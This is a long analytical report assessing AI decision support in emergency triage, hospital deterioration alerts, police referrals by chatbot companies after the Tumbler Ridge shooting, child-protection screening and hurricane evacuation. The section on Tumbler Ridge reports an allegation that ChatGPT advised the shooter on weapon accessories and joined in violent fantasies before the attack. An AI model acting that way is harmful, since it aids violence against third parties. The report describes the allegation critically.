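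Faster care is valuable in a crowded department, but the time saved does not show whether the lower ratings were safe. The share of visits in the two most urgent levels fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. An assessor would want to know how many patients rated 4 or 5 turned out to be critically ill before and after the hospitals introduced the software. They introduced it between May 2021 and April 2023, while American emergency departments were still recovering from the pandemic, so the mix of patients may have changed too. The three departments started at different times, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The cost analysis also leaves out the 2.2% of visits in which patients left before staff had decided what to do with them, and poor triage can harm people who give up waiting.

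Levin and Steinhart worked for Danaher, whose subsidiary Beckman Coulter sells the software. A companion study, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), also lists Beckman Coulter among its affiliations. Hinson, Levin and colleagues estimate that if the software made a crowded department 5% more efficient, the hospital could pay up to $66.02 a visit for it before losing money, or up to $4.69 if costs are counted differently.

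**The Istanbul study** had much more striking results. Boğa reports that the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester Triage System, a scale widely used in Europe. Complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%. I see several reasons to doubt these figures, which would justify rapid adoption if they were reliable.

The article describes the study as both randomised and observational. Seven months after data collection ended, an ethics committee approved it as non-interventional research on routine data, although the nurses had used three triage methods that were not the hospital's own.

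The groups also don't look randomly assigned. Boğa sorted patients in all three groups into good, moderate and poor risk, using the same definitions based on vital signs and symptoms. The poor-risk share was 9.9% with Infermedica and 20.0% with the Manchester scale. Random assignment would almost never produce such a difference between groups of 6,000. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start, which could explain many of the extra deaths, or the triage method influenced the risk category. It is also unclear why there were so many poor-risk patients, since the study excluded people with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for life-saving treatment.

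Other figures need explaining. Two doctors looked for triage errors in 300 records from each group, but the reported results are 57, 130 and 162 errors out of 6,000. At those rates, 300 records would contain about three, seven and eight errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 12,800 patients who rated their satisfaction out of ten, all those in the Infermedica group gave at least 8 and all those in the Manchester group gave at most 8.

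Even a sound version of this study could not show that the software shortened waits overall. The three groups shared one department and presumably the same doctors, so seeing Infermedica patients sooner may have made the others wait longer. Assigning whole days or shifts to each method would avoid this. Boğa accepts that the study can't establish cause and calls for trials at several hospitals. Until someone checks the underlying records, an assessor should give the results very little weight.

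Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs from **SHAKED** appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance after four hours and 7% after eight.

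Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but the difference could be due to chance. Low use also makes any benefit hard to detect. If a tool saves 20 minutes when a doctor opens it, and doctors open it for 30% of patients, the average saving is six minutes. The safety result is also weak, because even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with the tool, finding no adverse events would be compatible with a rate of about one in 380.

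Doctors were more likely to use SHAKED for radiology consultations, so they may have been saving it for cases worth the effort. Some tools make that effort unnecessary. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, found a clear difference between systems built into clinical work and those that only send alerts. It cites an American study of 6,848 pneumonia patients in which the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with decision support. By contrast, *Bridging the Gap* describes a Canadian emergency department where the software could not connect to the hospital's other systems, so staff had to print its advice and hand it to the doctors, which they did not always do.

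### Earlier escalation on hospital wards

A trial of an early warning system called CONCERN provides stronger evidence that software can save lives by prompting staff to act. The system looks for patterns in nurses' records, because a worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and write more notes, sometimes well before the patient's pulse or blood pressure changes. Casey (2025), in *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, reports that CONCERN predicted deterioration up to 42 hours earlier.

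Sarah Rossetti, Kenrick Cato and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use CONCERN or continue as before. The US National Institute of Nursing Research funded the work. NEJM Journal Watch reports that, among about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. According to AMIA, the American medical informatics association to which both lead researchers belong, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN and the average stay was more than half a day shorter. The reduction calculated from the raw death rates is larger, at 42%, which suggests that the two groups were not perfectly matched.

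The researchers also hoped to reduce unplanned transfers to intensive care, which the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists as a harm. Instead, these transfers rose by 24.9%. Nurses and doctors may have been moving patients early enough to help them, in which case the extra transfers helped the system save lives. A hospital that judged the system only by the number of transfers would have concluded that it was failing.

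The trial therefore supports earlier escalation when the patient is already in hospital and intensive care has room. If intensive care is full, the extra transfers will delay other patients' transfers. The result is also weak evidence about chatbots that send people to hospital from home, where emergencies are rarer and no nurse has been watching the patient. Because CONCERN relies on how nurses keep records, a hospital that changes its record-keeping needs to check the system again.

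Some hospitals use software that calls the emergency team automatically, because a tired doctor or nurse might ignore an alarm. Xi (2026) describes such a system in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*. The death rate was lower with the software, and the team received more calls. This is only an association, which is much weaker evidence than the CONCERN trial provides. The emergency team can also tire of false alarms.

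### Handing difficult cases to people

Deferring cases to a person creates a queue when they arrive faster than the person can review them. Suppose a telephone triage service receives 100 cases an hour, its system defers 20% of them, and the nurse on duty can review 12 an hour. Twenty cases reach the nurse every hour, so the backlog grows by eight an hour. After four hours, 32 people are waiting, and the next person deferred will wait two hours and 40 minutes. If the service then receives only 40 cases an hour, the nurse will need another eight hours to clear the backlog.

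Lowering the deferral rate to 12% would not be enough. The nurse could keep up on average, but cases arrive irregularly, and she can't work ahead when it is quiet. The next table assumes that a review takes five minutes on average and that both arrivals and review times vary at random. If λ cases reach her each hour and she can review μ, the average wait in hours is λ / (μ(μ − λ)).

| Share deferred | Cases an hour | Average wait for review |
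|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6 | 5 minutes |
| 8% | 8 | 10 minutes |
| 10% | 10 | 25 minutes |
| 11% | 11 | 55 minutes |
| 12% or more | 12 or more | Keeps growing |

An 8% rate seems manageable until calls rise to 150 an hour, when the nurse again receives 12 cases an hour. The rate may also rise in an epidemic, because more patients will be unlike those in the system's records. Difficult cases take longer than average. If they take seven and a half minutes each, the nurse can review only eight an hour, and even an 8% rate is too high on an ordinary day.

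The nurse may respond by working faster. At 20 cases an hour, she would have three minutes for each, and she might well end up approving whatever the system suggests, which would make the human review mostly a formality.

The assessor should ask for the deferral rate in the busiest hour of the past year and compare it with the staff on duty at the time. The assessor should also check what happens to patients while they wait. If the service treats every deferred case as urgent until a nurse has looked at it, deferral causes false alarms. If patients wait at home, they need clear instructions about when to call an ambulance.

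The service has room for only eight or nine reviews an hour, so it has to choose the cases well. It is better to send nurses the kinds of case in which they make fewer harmful errors than the system does, because the system's stated confidence can be a poor guide. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that a person can have good reason to delegate certain kinds of decision to an imperfectly aligned system, but almost never every kind.

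### Explanations, second opinions and deciding first

Explanations can make over-reliance worse, though developers often offer them as the remedy. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. In the paper's own study, 121 people chose among three AI advisors on everyday dilemmas. The most popular advisor, with 40% of selections, gave reasons that matched the person's values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. Agreeable reasons can apparently make up for an unwelcome recommendation, which is useful if the recommendation is right.

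In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the explanations were images highlighting the parts of an X-ray that had influenced the model. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without these explanations and by 9.1 points with them, which is not clearly better. Explanations have reduced overreliance when they made the advice easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in experiments with 731 people solving mazes with AI help. In triage, the equivalent might be a line such as "oxygen 89% at 14:10", which a nurse can compare with the monitor in seconds.

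A second opinion helps only if it adds information the first one lacks. epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a study in which triage nurses and a model both predicted which emergency patients the hospital would admit. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, and combining the two did no better than the model alone. CONCERN, by contrast, draws on worries that the usual measurements miss. Two language models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so the assessor should check how often the second adviser is right when the first is wrong. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found that always showing people a second opinion made them less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI, but also less likely to follow right advice.

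Asking people to decide before they see the advice has better support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, a short wait and advice only on request. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. In a hospital, recording the nurse's first rating would also let the assessor see how often the advice changed a right answer or corrected a wrong one in live use.

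Shahar Shelly, the neurologist who developed SHAKED, worries that doctors who always have help will lose the ability to decide without it. *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans make more mistakes"; Shahaf, 2026), an article published in partnership with Shelly's hospital, reports his proposal to leave a deliberate gap in the system's reasoning for the doctor to fill. Shelly also thinks that people make far more mistakes than such systems do, so the skill the gap preserves would have to outweigh the errors it allows. Doctors were already abandoning SHAKED as their shifts wore on, and a compulsory extra step could make them stop using it sooner, so a hospital testing the gap should include the last two hours of a night shift.

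## Deciding whether to report a person as a danger

AI companies now report people to the police as future killers, usually knowing nothing about them except what they typed. The companies' best-known decision not to report someone came before a mass shooting. But a person who is wrongly reported gets no benefit comparable to the examination that a patient wrongly sent to hospital receives.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

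In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

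Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not referred the account to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the same account. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

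The decision could have gone differently at five stages.

The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) argues that detection worked and that the failure came afterwards. This is true of Van Rootselaar's first account, but OpenAI found her second only after her name became public, despite having a system meant to catch banned users who return. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a *Mother Jones* investigation alleging that ChatGPT advised her on weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If any of those chats took place after the June ban, OpenAI missed a second and perhaps clearer warning.

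About a dozen employees read the flagged conversations, and some recommended contacting the police. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it must read. In this case, though, the reviewers had months to spare. They disagreed about what the chats meant, and more staff might not have resolved the disagreement.

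The company's leaders decided that the chats did not show a credible and imminent risk. The attack came eight months later, so they may have been right in June that it was not imminent. A test of imminence tends to miss people who plan slowly. The revised criteria no longer require a user to mention a target, means and time, but OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still reserves referrals for an "imminent and credible risk". O'Leary's assurance that the company would now refer the account therefore depends on how loosely its staff interpret "imminent".

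O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which was before the attack. She did not say whether anyone had applied the newer criteria to accounts the company had already banned. Any organisation that lowers a threshold should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

OpenAI chose between banning the person and reporting them to the police, but a ban has its own risks. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones (2026) that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk, and that it leaves the person free to use another chatbot. A ban may also stop the company from seeing what the person is planning.

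Local police already knew of Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs, and had at one point seized guns there and later returned them, though these were not the guns she used. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that she had also made a game on Roblox, a platform popular with children, that simulated a mass shooting. One more warning might have changed nothing, or the chats might have helped police make sense of the earlier warnings. British Columbia's government takes the second view, asserting that one telephone call could have prevented the tragedy (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Nobody can test that claim now, and it depends as much on what would have happened after the call as on the call itself.

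### Lawsuits, legislation and referrals since

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more in early September (The New York Times, 2026). The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the province's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. OpenAI said it would continue to engage in good faith. The province filed its own suit in California later that month, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). Without the chats, outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers or the leaders interpreted them more accurately.

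In April, no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats. The federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) explains that the bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and set up crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. British Columbia welcomed the bill but had wanted more. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the official review of the bill's effect on constitutional rights, reached the House of Commons in October. It lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among those the bill may affect.

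OpenAI has meanwhile reported more people. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no figure for earlier quarters, and no count of arrests. OpenAI has more than 800 million users, so 200 referrals is about one for every four million users, and the threshold still seems high. OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots and links to two news stories as support.

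In one of those stories, police accused a Brazilian farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's government. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

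IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on *USA Today*, describes a 25-year-old man in Florida who told ChatGPT in detail how he would kill his former girlfriend. After a tip from OpenAI, federal agents gave a sheriff's office two months of his messages, again without ChatGPT's replies. Officers checked on the woman and found that he had been harassing her by phone and on social media. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

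This referral probably protected someone, but it also shows how hard it is to judge whether a referral worked. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, reports that the man had claimed to have bought several guns, while his lawyer said he owned none. Nobody will ever know whether he would have killed the woman he threatened. The Korean report also dates his threat to kill her "by the end of this month" to March, but the sheriff's office received the messages in May. If both dates are right, his deadline had passed before local police could act.

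### Why most flags are wrong

Mass attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector will mostly flag people who would never commit one. In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 will carry out an attack. A detector flags 90% of the attackers and one in 10,000 of the other users. Staff review every flag and refer to the police 80% of the flagged attackers and 5% of the other flagged users.

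| | Will attack | Will not attack | Share who will attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Referred after review | 72 | about 500 | 13% |

A flag from the detector raises the chance that a person is an attacker from one in a million to almost one in a hundred. Yet more than 99% of its flags are wrong, and a company that sent them all to the police would report about 111 harmless people for each attacker.

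Human review catches many of the false flags, because a reader can often tell a novelist from someone making plans. In this example, it removes 95% of them. At half an hour each, reviewing 10,000 flags would take about 5,000 hours, or a year's work for three full-time reviewers. If the detector instead flagged one in 1,000 harmless users, the company would need about 30 reviewers.

Reviewers at an AI company cannot find the ten attackers whom the detector missed, and in this example they wrongly clear another 18. They also do not normally know facts that are not in the chats, such as whether a user owns a gun, has threatened a classmate or has just left hospital, but the police or a school may.

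Combining the chats with information from other sources can help more than rereading the chats. Suppose that, among flagged users, attackers are ten times as likely as the others to have had an earlier police visit involving weapons. Finding such a visit would multiply the odds of an attack by ten, raising the chance from 0.9% to about 8%. Threat assessment teams combine information in roughly this way. People trained in mental health and policing work together to gather information from family, school and work before deciding how to intervene.

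The example counts only attacks, which makes the detector look worse than it might be. Some of the 10,000 "false" flags would concern people stalking a former partner or thinking of suicide, who might benefit from intervention. The Florida man might well have been one of them. But these people need different responses, so a company that counts every troubled user as a successful detection will overstate the case for calling the police.

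### What a wrong report can do

The most serious risk of reporting someone is that a police visit ends in violence. *The Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings in the United States, which begins in 2015, records signs of mental illness in about a fifth of the people killed. This is good reason to worry about sending armed officers to someone in distress, but it can't be used to calculate the risk per visit because the database leaves out visits that ended peacefully. The risk also differs between countries, and it may be higher when an officer has read only violent messages and arrives expecting a fight.

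Loss of privacy is more certain, since anyone whose account is reviewed loses it as soon as staff read the chats. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. In a policy published in August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the private nature of these conversations. Michael German, a civil liberties advocate and former FBI agent, told *Mother Jones* that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often mishandled the reports they receive. This is expert opinion, though the arithmetic above supports his point about false alarms.

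People may also stop seeking help if they expect to be reported. The closest evidence comes from psychotherapy. In 1976 California's highest court ruled in *Tarasoff* that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient threatens, and many other states adopted some version of this duty. *Doing Their Duty* (Griffin Edwards, 2014) compared states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%. This might be because patients hid their violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is far from conclusive, since states differ in many other ways that affect homicide, but it directly challenges the assumption that more warnings always lead to fewer deaths.

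The possibility of being reported may affect chatbot users less than therapy patients, because few people read a company's referral policy. It may also affect them more, because they can switch in seconds to another chatbot, including one that runs on their own computer and sends no reports to anyone.

### How low should the threshold be?

The case for a lower threshold begins with the fact that most mistaken referrals would cause much less suffering than the attack in Tumbler Ridge, where eight people died. In the invented example, the company's review process leads it to refer about seven harmless people for each attacker. By the usual threshold calculation, this is worthwhile if a missed attack is more than seven times as bad as a mistaken referral, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is.

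A second argument is that normally only the company can see a warning sign in a chatbot conversation, whereas other users can report a threat on social media. Threat assessment specialists told *Mother Jones* that before many mass shootings, people who had noticed something failed to share it, and each knew too little to act on it. If the company must be nearly certain before it tells anyone, the same failure will happen again.

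The case against is that the calculation assumes a referral prevents the attack. Suppose the police stop only one in ten of the attackers reported to them. After review, there are about 70 false reports for each attack prevented, which many people would still accept. If the company instead skipped the review and referred every flag, it would report 18 more attackers and 9,500 more harmless people, or about 5,300 false reports for each additional attack prevented. If one police visit in 1,000 seriously injured someone, there would be about five serious injuries for each additional attack prevented, before counting any effect on people who stop seeking help. Police who receive thousands of empty reports may also respond more slowly to real ones.

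I find the case for a moderately lower threshold persuasive, provided someone who can check other records receives the report before armed officers do. The cases for reporting every flag and for waiting until danger is imminent are weak. A company also has options between a ban and a police report, such as asking a specialist team for advice or contacting someone the user has chosen in advance. In April OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could receive notifications when they may need support. That could help a person in despair, but it could be useless or dangerous if the user is threatening that contact.

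The number of reports about child sexual abuse material is a poor guide to how many violence referrals a company should make. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company made 126,597 child-exploitation reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report such material once they know of it, and the image itself can be evidence of a crime. A violence referral is mostly a prediction of what someone will do, so the same number of referrals would contain far more mistakes.

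OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of bans. An assessor would need the number of flags, reviews and referrals, what the police found each time, and whether anyone came to harm during a visit. The hardest figure to get is the number of people who committed violence after the company decided not to report them. OpenAI learned about Tumbler Ridge because the attack was international news, and it would probably never hear of an assault reported only in a local paper.

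### Child-protection screening

Child-protection agencies have faced a similar decision for much longer. A child left with a violent parent may die, and removing a child who was safe may do lasting damage to the child and the family.

Researchers disagree about how the harms compare. Joseph Doyle's *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (2007) used the fact that some investigators in Illinois were quicker than others to recommend removal. Among children whose cases could have gone either way, those who went into foster care tended to have more trouble with the law, more teenage births and lower earnings. *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, by Max Gross and Jason Baron (2022), used the same approach in Michigan and found that foster care made such children safer and improved their schooling. The studies cover different places and periods, and foster care may have been better in Michigan.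 A weighting of these harms that suits one agency could therefore be wrong for another.

Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone calls its hotline about a child. The tool uses county records to produce a score from 1 to 20, and a hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator. For the highest scores, the county requires an investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception. The problem of rare events is much milder here than at a chatbot company, because someone was already worried enough about the child to call.

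The score mainly predicts whether the agency will remove the child from home within two years. Removal is a proxy for danger to the child, so if officials and courts removed children from poor families too readily in the past, the score will rate similar families as dangerous.

For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

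This finding is more encouraging than the study in which biased advice misled clinicians reading hospital cases. One likely reason is that hotline workers had their own information, from the caller and the family's file, and had made these decisions before they had the tool. New staff who have always worked with a score might be less likely to notice when it is wrong. The hotline workers also missed some wrong scores.

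Overrides can also change who is investigated. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of the county's decisions. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and the workers' decisions reduced it to 9. In interviews, the workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the tool could not take into account. The algorithm-only figure is hypothetical because the county has never let the tool decide alone, and a smaller gap does not show that the right children were investigated.

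The tool was still in use in January 2023, when the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether it discriminated against families with disabilities. Oregon had stopped using a similar tool the year before. In 2018, Allegheny County had replaced the version with the faulty scores, so a buyer can't assume that its own staff would catch errors in a newer one. The buyer can test whether they would by running a simulation with wrong scores planted among past cases.

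## Deciding when to warn, evacuate and send relief in a disaster

Unlike a mistaken report to the police, which harms one person or one family, a mistaken evacuation order can put a million people on the road, where some may die. Officials can avoid many such evacuation mistakes by waiting for a better forecast, but waiting uses up the hours people need to leave.

Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) identified 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that might be useful to American emergency managers in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. They divided the work into 45 tasks and found at least nine products for each, though most products cover only a small part of a task. About 53% of the products support the response to a disaster, 36% support recovery and 12% support preparation, although emergency managers spend most of their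 time on preparation. Only a quarter were built for emergencies, and nearly half are general tools with no record of use in one. Few products help organisations to coordinate with each other or deal directly with survivors.

In evacuations, AI is mostly used to predict how a fire will spread, how deep a flood will be or how long traffic will take to clear. Officials still decide whether to order an evacuation, and conventional rule-based software usually delivers the order.

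The RAND survey covers products on sale, but RAND did not test whether they work. About three-quarters have documented use at several sites, which Jensen and colleagues warn is not evidence of performance. Fewer than 1% come from a company that claims to follow either of the two main standards for governing AI. The researchers also used language models to collect public information, much of it from the companies, so the survey probably favours firms with good websites. Independent research does not supply the missing evidence, since Liu and colleagues found little verification of the algorithms that make decisions in automated emergency response.

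### When to stop waiting

An official watching a hurricane can decide again every few hours whether to escalate, but the usual threshold calculation treats escalation as a single decision. Suppose forecasters give a storm a 30% chance of striking the city in 36 hours. The harms below are invented and cover deaths, injuries and financial losses.

- Evacuating now does 10 units of harm whether or not the storm strikes, and gets everyone out.
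- A strike on a city that has not evacuated does 100 units.
- Evacuating in 12 hours' time does 12 units, because people have to rush, and another 10 if the storm strikes, because some of them don't get out.

An unnecessary evacuation causes 10 units of loss, and a missed one causes 90 more than a timely one, so the threshold for ordering an evacuation is a 10% chance (10/100) that it will be needed. A 30% chance is above that threshold, but whether the official should order the evacuation at once also depends on what the next forecasts will show, which differs between places. The table shows the results for 100 such storms in two cities.

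| | Norfolk | Miami |
|---|---|---|
| Look likely to strike after 12 hours | 36, of which 29 do | 70, of which 28 do |
| Look unlikely to strike after 12 hours | 64, of which 1 does | 30, of which 2 do |
| Average harm if the city always evacuates now | 10 | 10 |
| Average harm if it waits, then evacuates if a strike looks likely | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Unnecessary evacuations if it evacuates now | 70 | 70 |
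| Unnecessary evacuations if it waits | 7 | 42 |

For Norfolk, the harm from waiting is (36 × 12 + 29 × 10 + 1 × 100) / 100 = 8.2. The official there should wait, and the one in Miami should order the evacuation, although both have the same 30% forecast. The decision in Norfolk depends on how quickly people can leave. If a late evacuation left so many people behind that it caused more than about 16 units of harm, instead of 10, Norfolk should evacuate immediately too.

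In *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, Regnier and Harr used 53 years of hurricane tracks to simulate 10,000 storms and estimate how often a city would prepare needlessly if it wanted to be ready for 90% of the storms that strike. With preparations that take 24 hours, Norfolk would prepare needlessly for 36% of threatening storms and Miami for 48%. If preparations take longer than about 40 hours, shortening them would hardly reduce false alarms unless they then took less than 40. In New Orleans, the biggest gain came from cutting preparation time from 24 hours to 18.

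In *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, Regnier and Harr (2006) estimated that planning for future forecasts yields savings of up to 8% compared with treating each forecast as the last. According to *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, officials who accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a strike must still expect at least 76% of their evacuations to be unnecessary, given typical clearance times, and more than 90% in some places.

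These percentages are probably too high for today, because the storm model behind them used only past tracks and forecasts have since become much more accurate. According to the US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), errors in Atlantic track forecasts one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. The reasoning in the example still holds. A system that reports only the chance of a strike gives officials in Norfolk and Miami the same advice, so an assessor should ask whether a system also estimates how much the next forecast will help and how long it will take to evacuate the city.

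### AI forecasts and record-breaking weather

AI is now among the best tools for predicting where a hurricane will go. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the official track forecasts up to three days ahead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that it was again the most accurate public model for tracks in the season to early September. Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October, conventional models first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle.

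A storm's strength is harder to predict than its track. DeepMind's model predicted Isaias's strength less accurately than the official forecast did. In 2025, the official errors for Atlantic storm strength were 40% to 50% larger than the five-year average at two and a half to five days ahead, largely because so many storms strengthened suddenly. DeepMind's model did about as well as the official forecast that year. Officials need to know both track and strength when ordering an evacuation, because a stronger storm can push the sea further inland and endanger people who would otherwise be safe at home. The track is also still uncertain when officials have to act. The Hurricane Center issues a watch about 48 hours before dangerous winds arrive, and its average track error at that range was about 100 km in 2025.

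Researchers disagree about whether AI can predict weather more extreme than any in its training data. In April, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the main high-resolution European model, which calculates the weather from physical equations, predicted record heat, cold and wind better than AI models did. By October, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) had reported the opposite for heat.

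Much of the difference comes from the kind of forecast. The AI models in the first comparison each give a single forecast, and their training rewards them for predicting the average of everything that might happen. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 34°C or 42°C, the best single forecast by that measure is 38°C, which hides the risk of 42°C. Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possibilities. They examined land temperatures throughout 2022 and counted the local heat records that were hotter than every forecast in the set.

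| Forecasting system | Records hotter than every forecast | Records that occurred for every 100 predicted |
|---|---|---|
| European physical ensemble | 39–45% | 148 |
| The same ensemble with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | about 95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 97 |

The first column covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, and the second covers three days ahead. The correction, a standard technique, almost eliminates the physical ensemble's disadvantage in missed records but makes it predict too many. Only the AI ensembles did well on both measures.

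The October study is the better guide for an agency that uses ensembles to plan for heat, although it covers only one year and does not cover wind or floods. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adds some support. It measured how much useful information single forecasts contain instead of taking their values literally, and found that AI models had greater potential accuracy than physics-based models on record-breaking events. But someone reading a single AI forecast takes its value literally, so the April warning still applies to a product that displays only one number.

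### Evacuation can kill more people than the hazard

After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011, nursing homes outside the compulsory evacuation zone moved their residents to protect them from radiation. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) covers 715 people who had lived in five of these homes. The death rate after the disaster was 2.7 times the rate before it. The change in individual homes ranged from a slight fall to nearly a tripling, which suggests that the care residents received during and after the move strongly affected their risk of dying.

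Nomura, Blangiardo and colleagues' later study, *Post-nuclear disaster evacuation and survival amongst elderly people in Fukushima* (2016), separated the effect of moving from that of the disaster. It compared residents who moved with residents who stayed, across seven facilities. Those who moved had 1.8 times the risk of death of those who stayed, and the first move was the most dangerous. Living through the disaster made no clear difference by itself. The facilities did not choose at random whether to evacuate, so differences in staffing and supplies may explain part of the gap.

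In *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, Murakami and colleagues (2015) estimated that 191 residents lost about 11,000 days of life in total because three nursing homes were evacuated rapidly. If everyone had stayed until a planned evacuation in June, the residents and 184 staff would have lost about 27 days between them to radiation. Even if each person had received a dose of 100 millisieverts, far more than they would have received by staying, the total loss would have been 5,800 days.

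Dosa and colleagues (2012), in *To Evacuate or Shelter in Place*, studied 36,389 American nursing-home residents exposed to four hurricanes and estimated that evacuation raised the share who died within 90 days by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points. Staying can be worse, though. Thirty-five people drowned in 2005 when Hurricane Katrina flooded St Rita's, a nursing home near New Orleans that had not evacuated.

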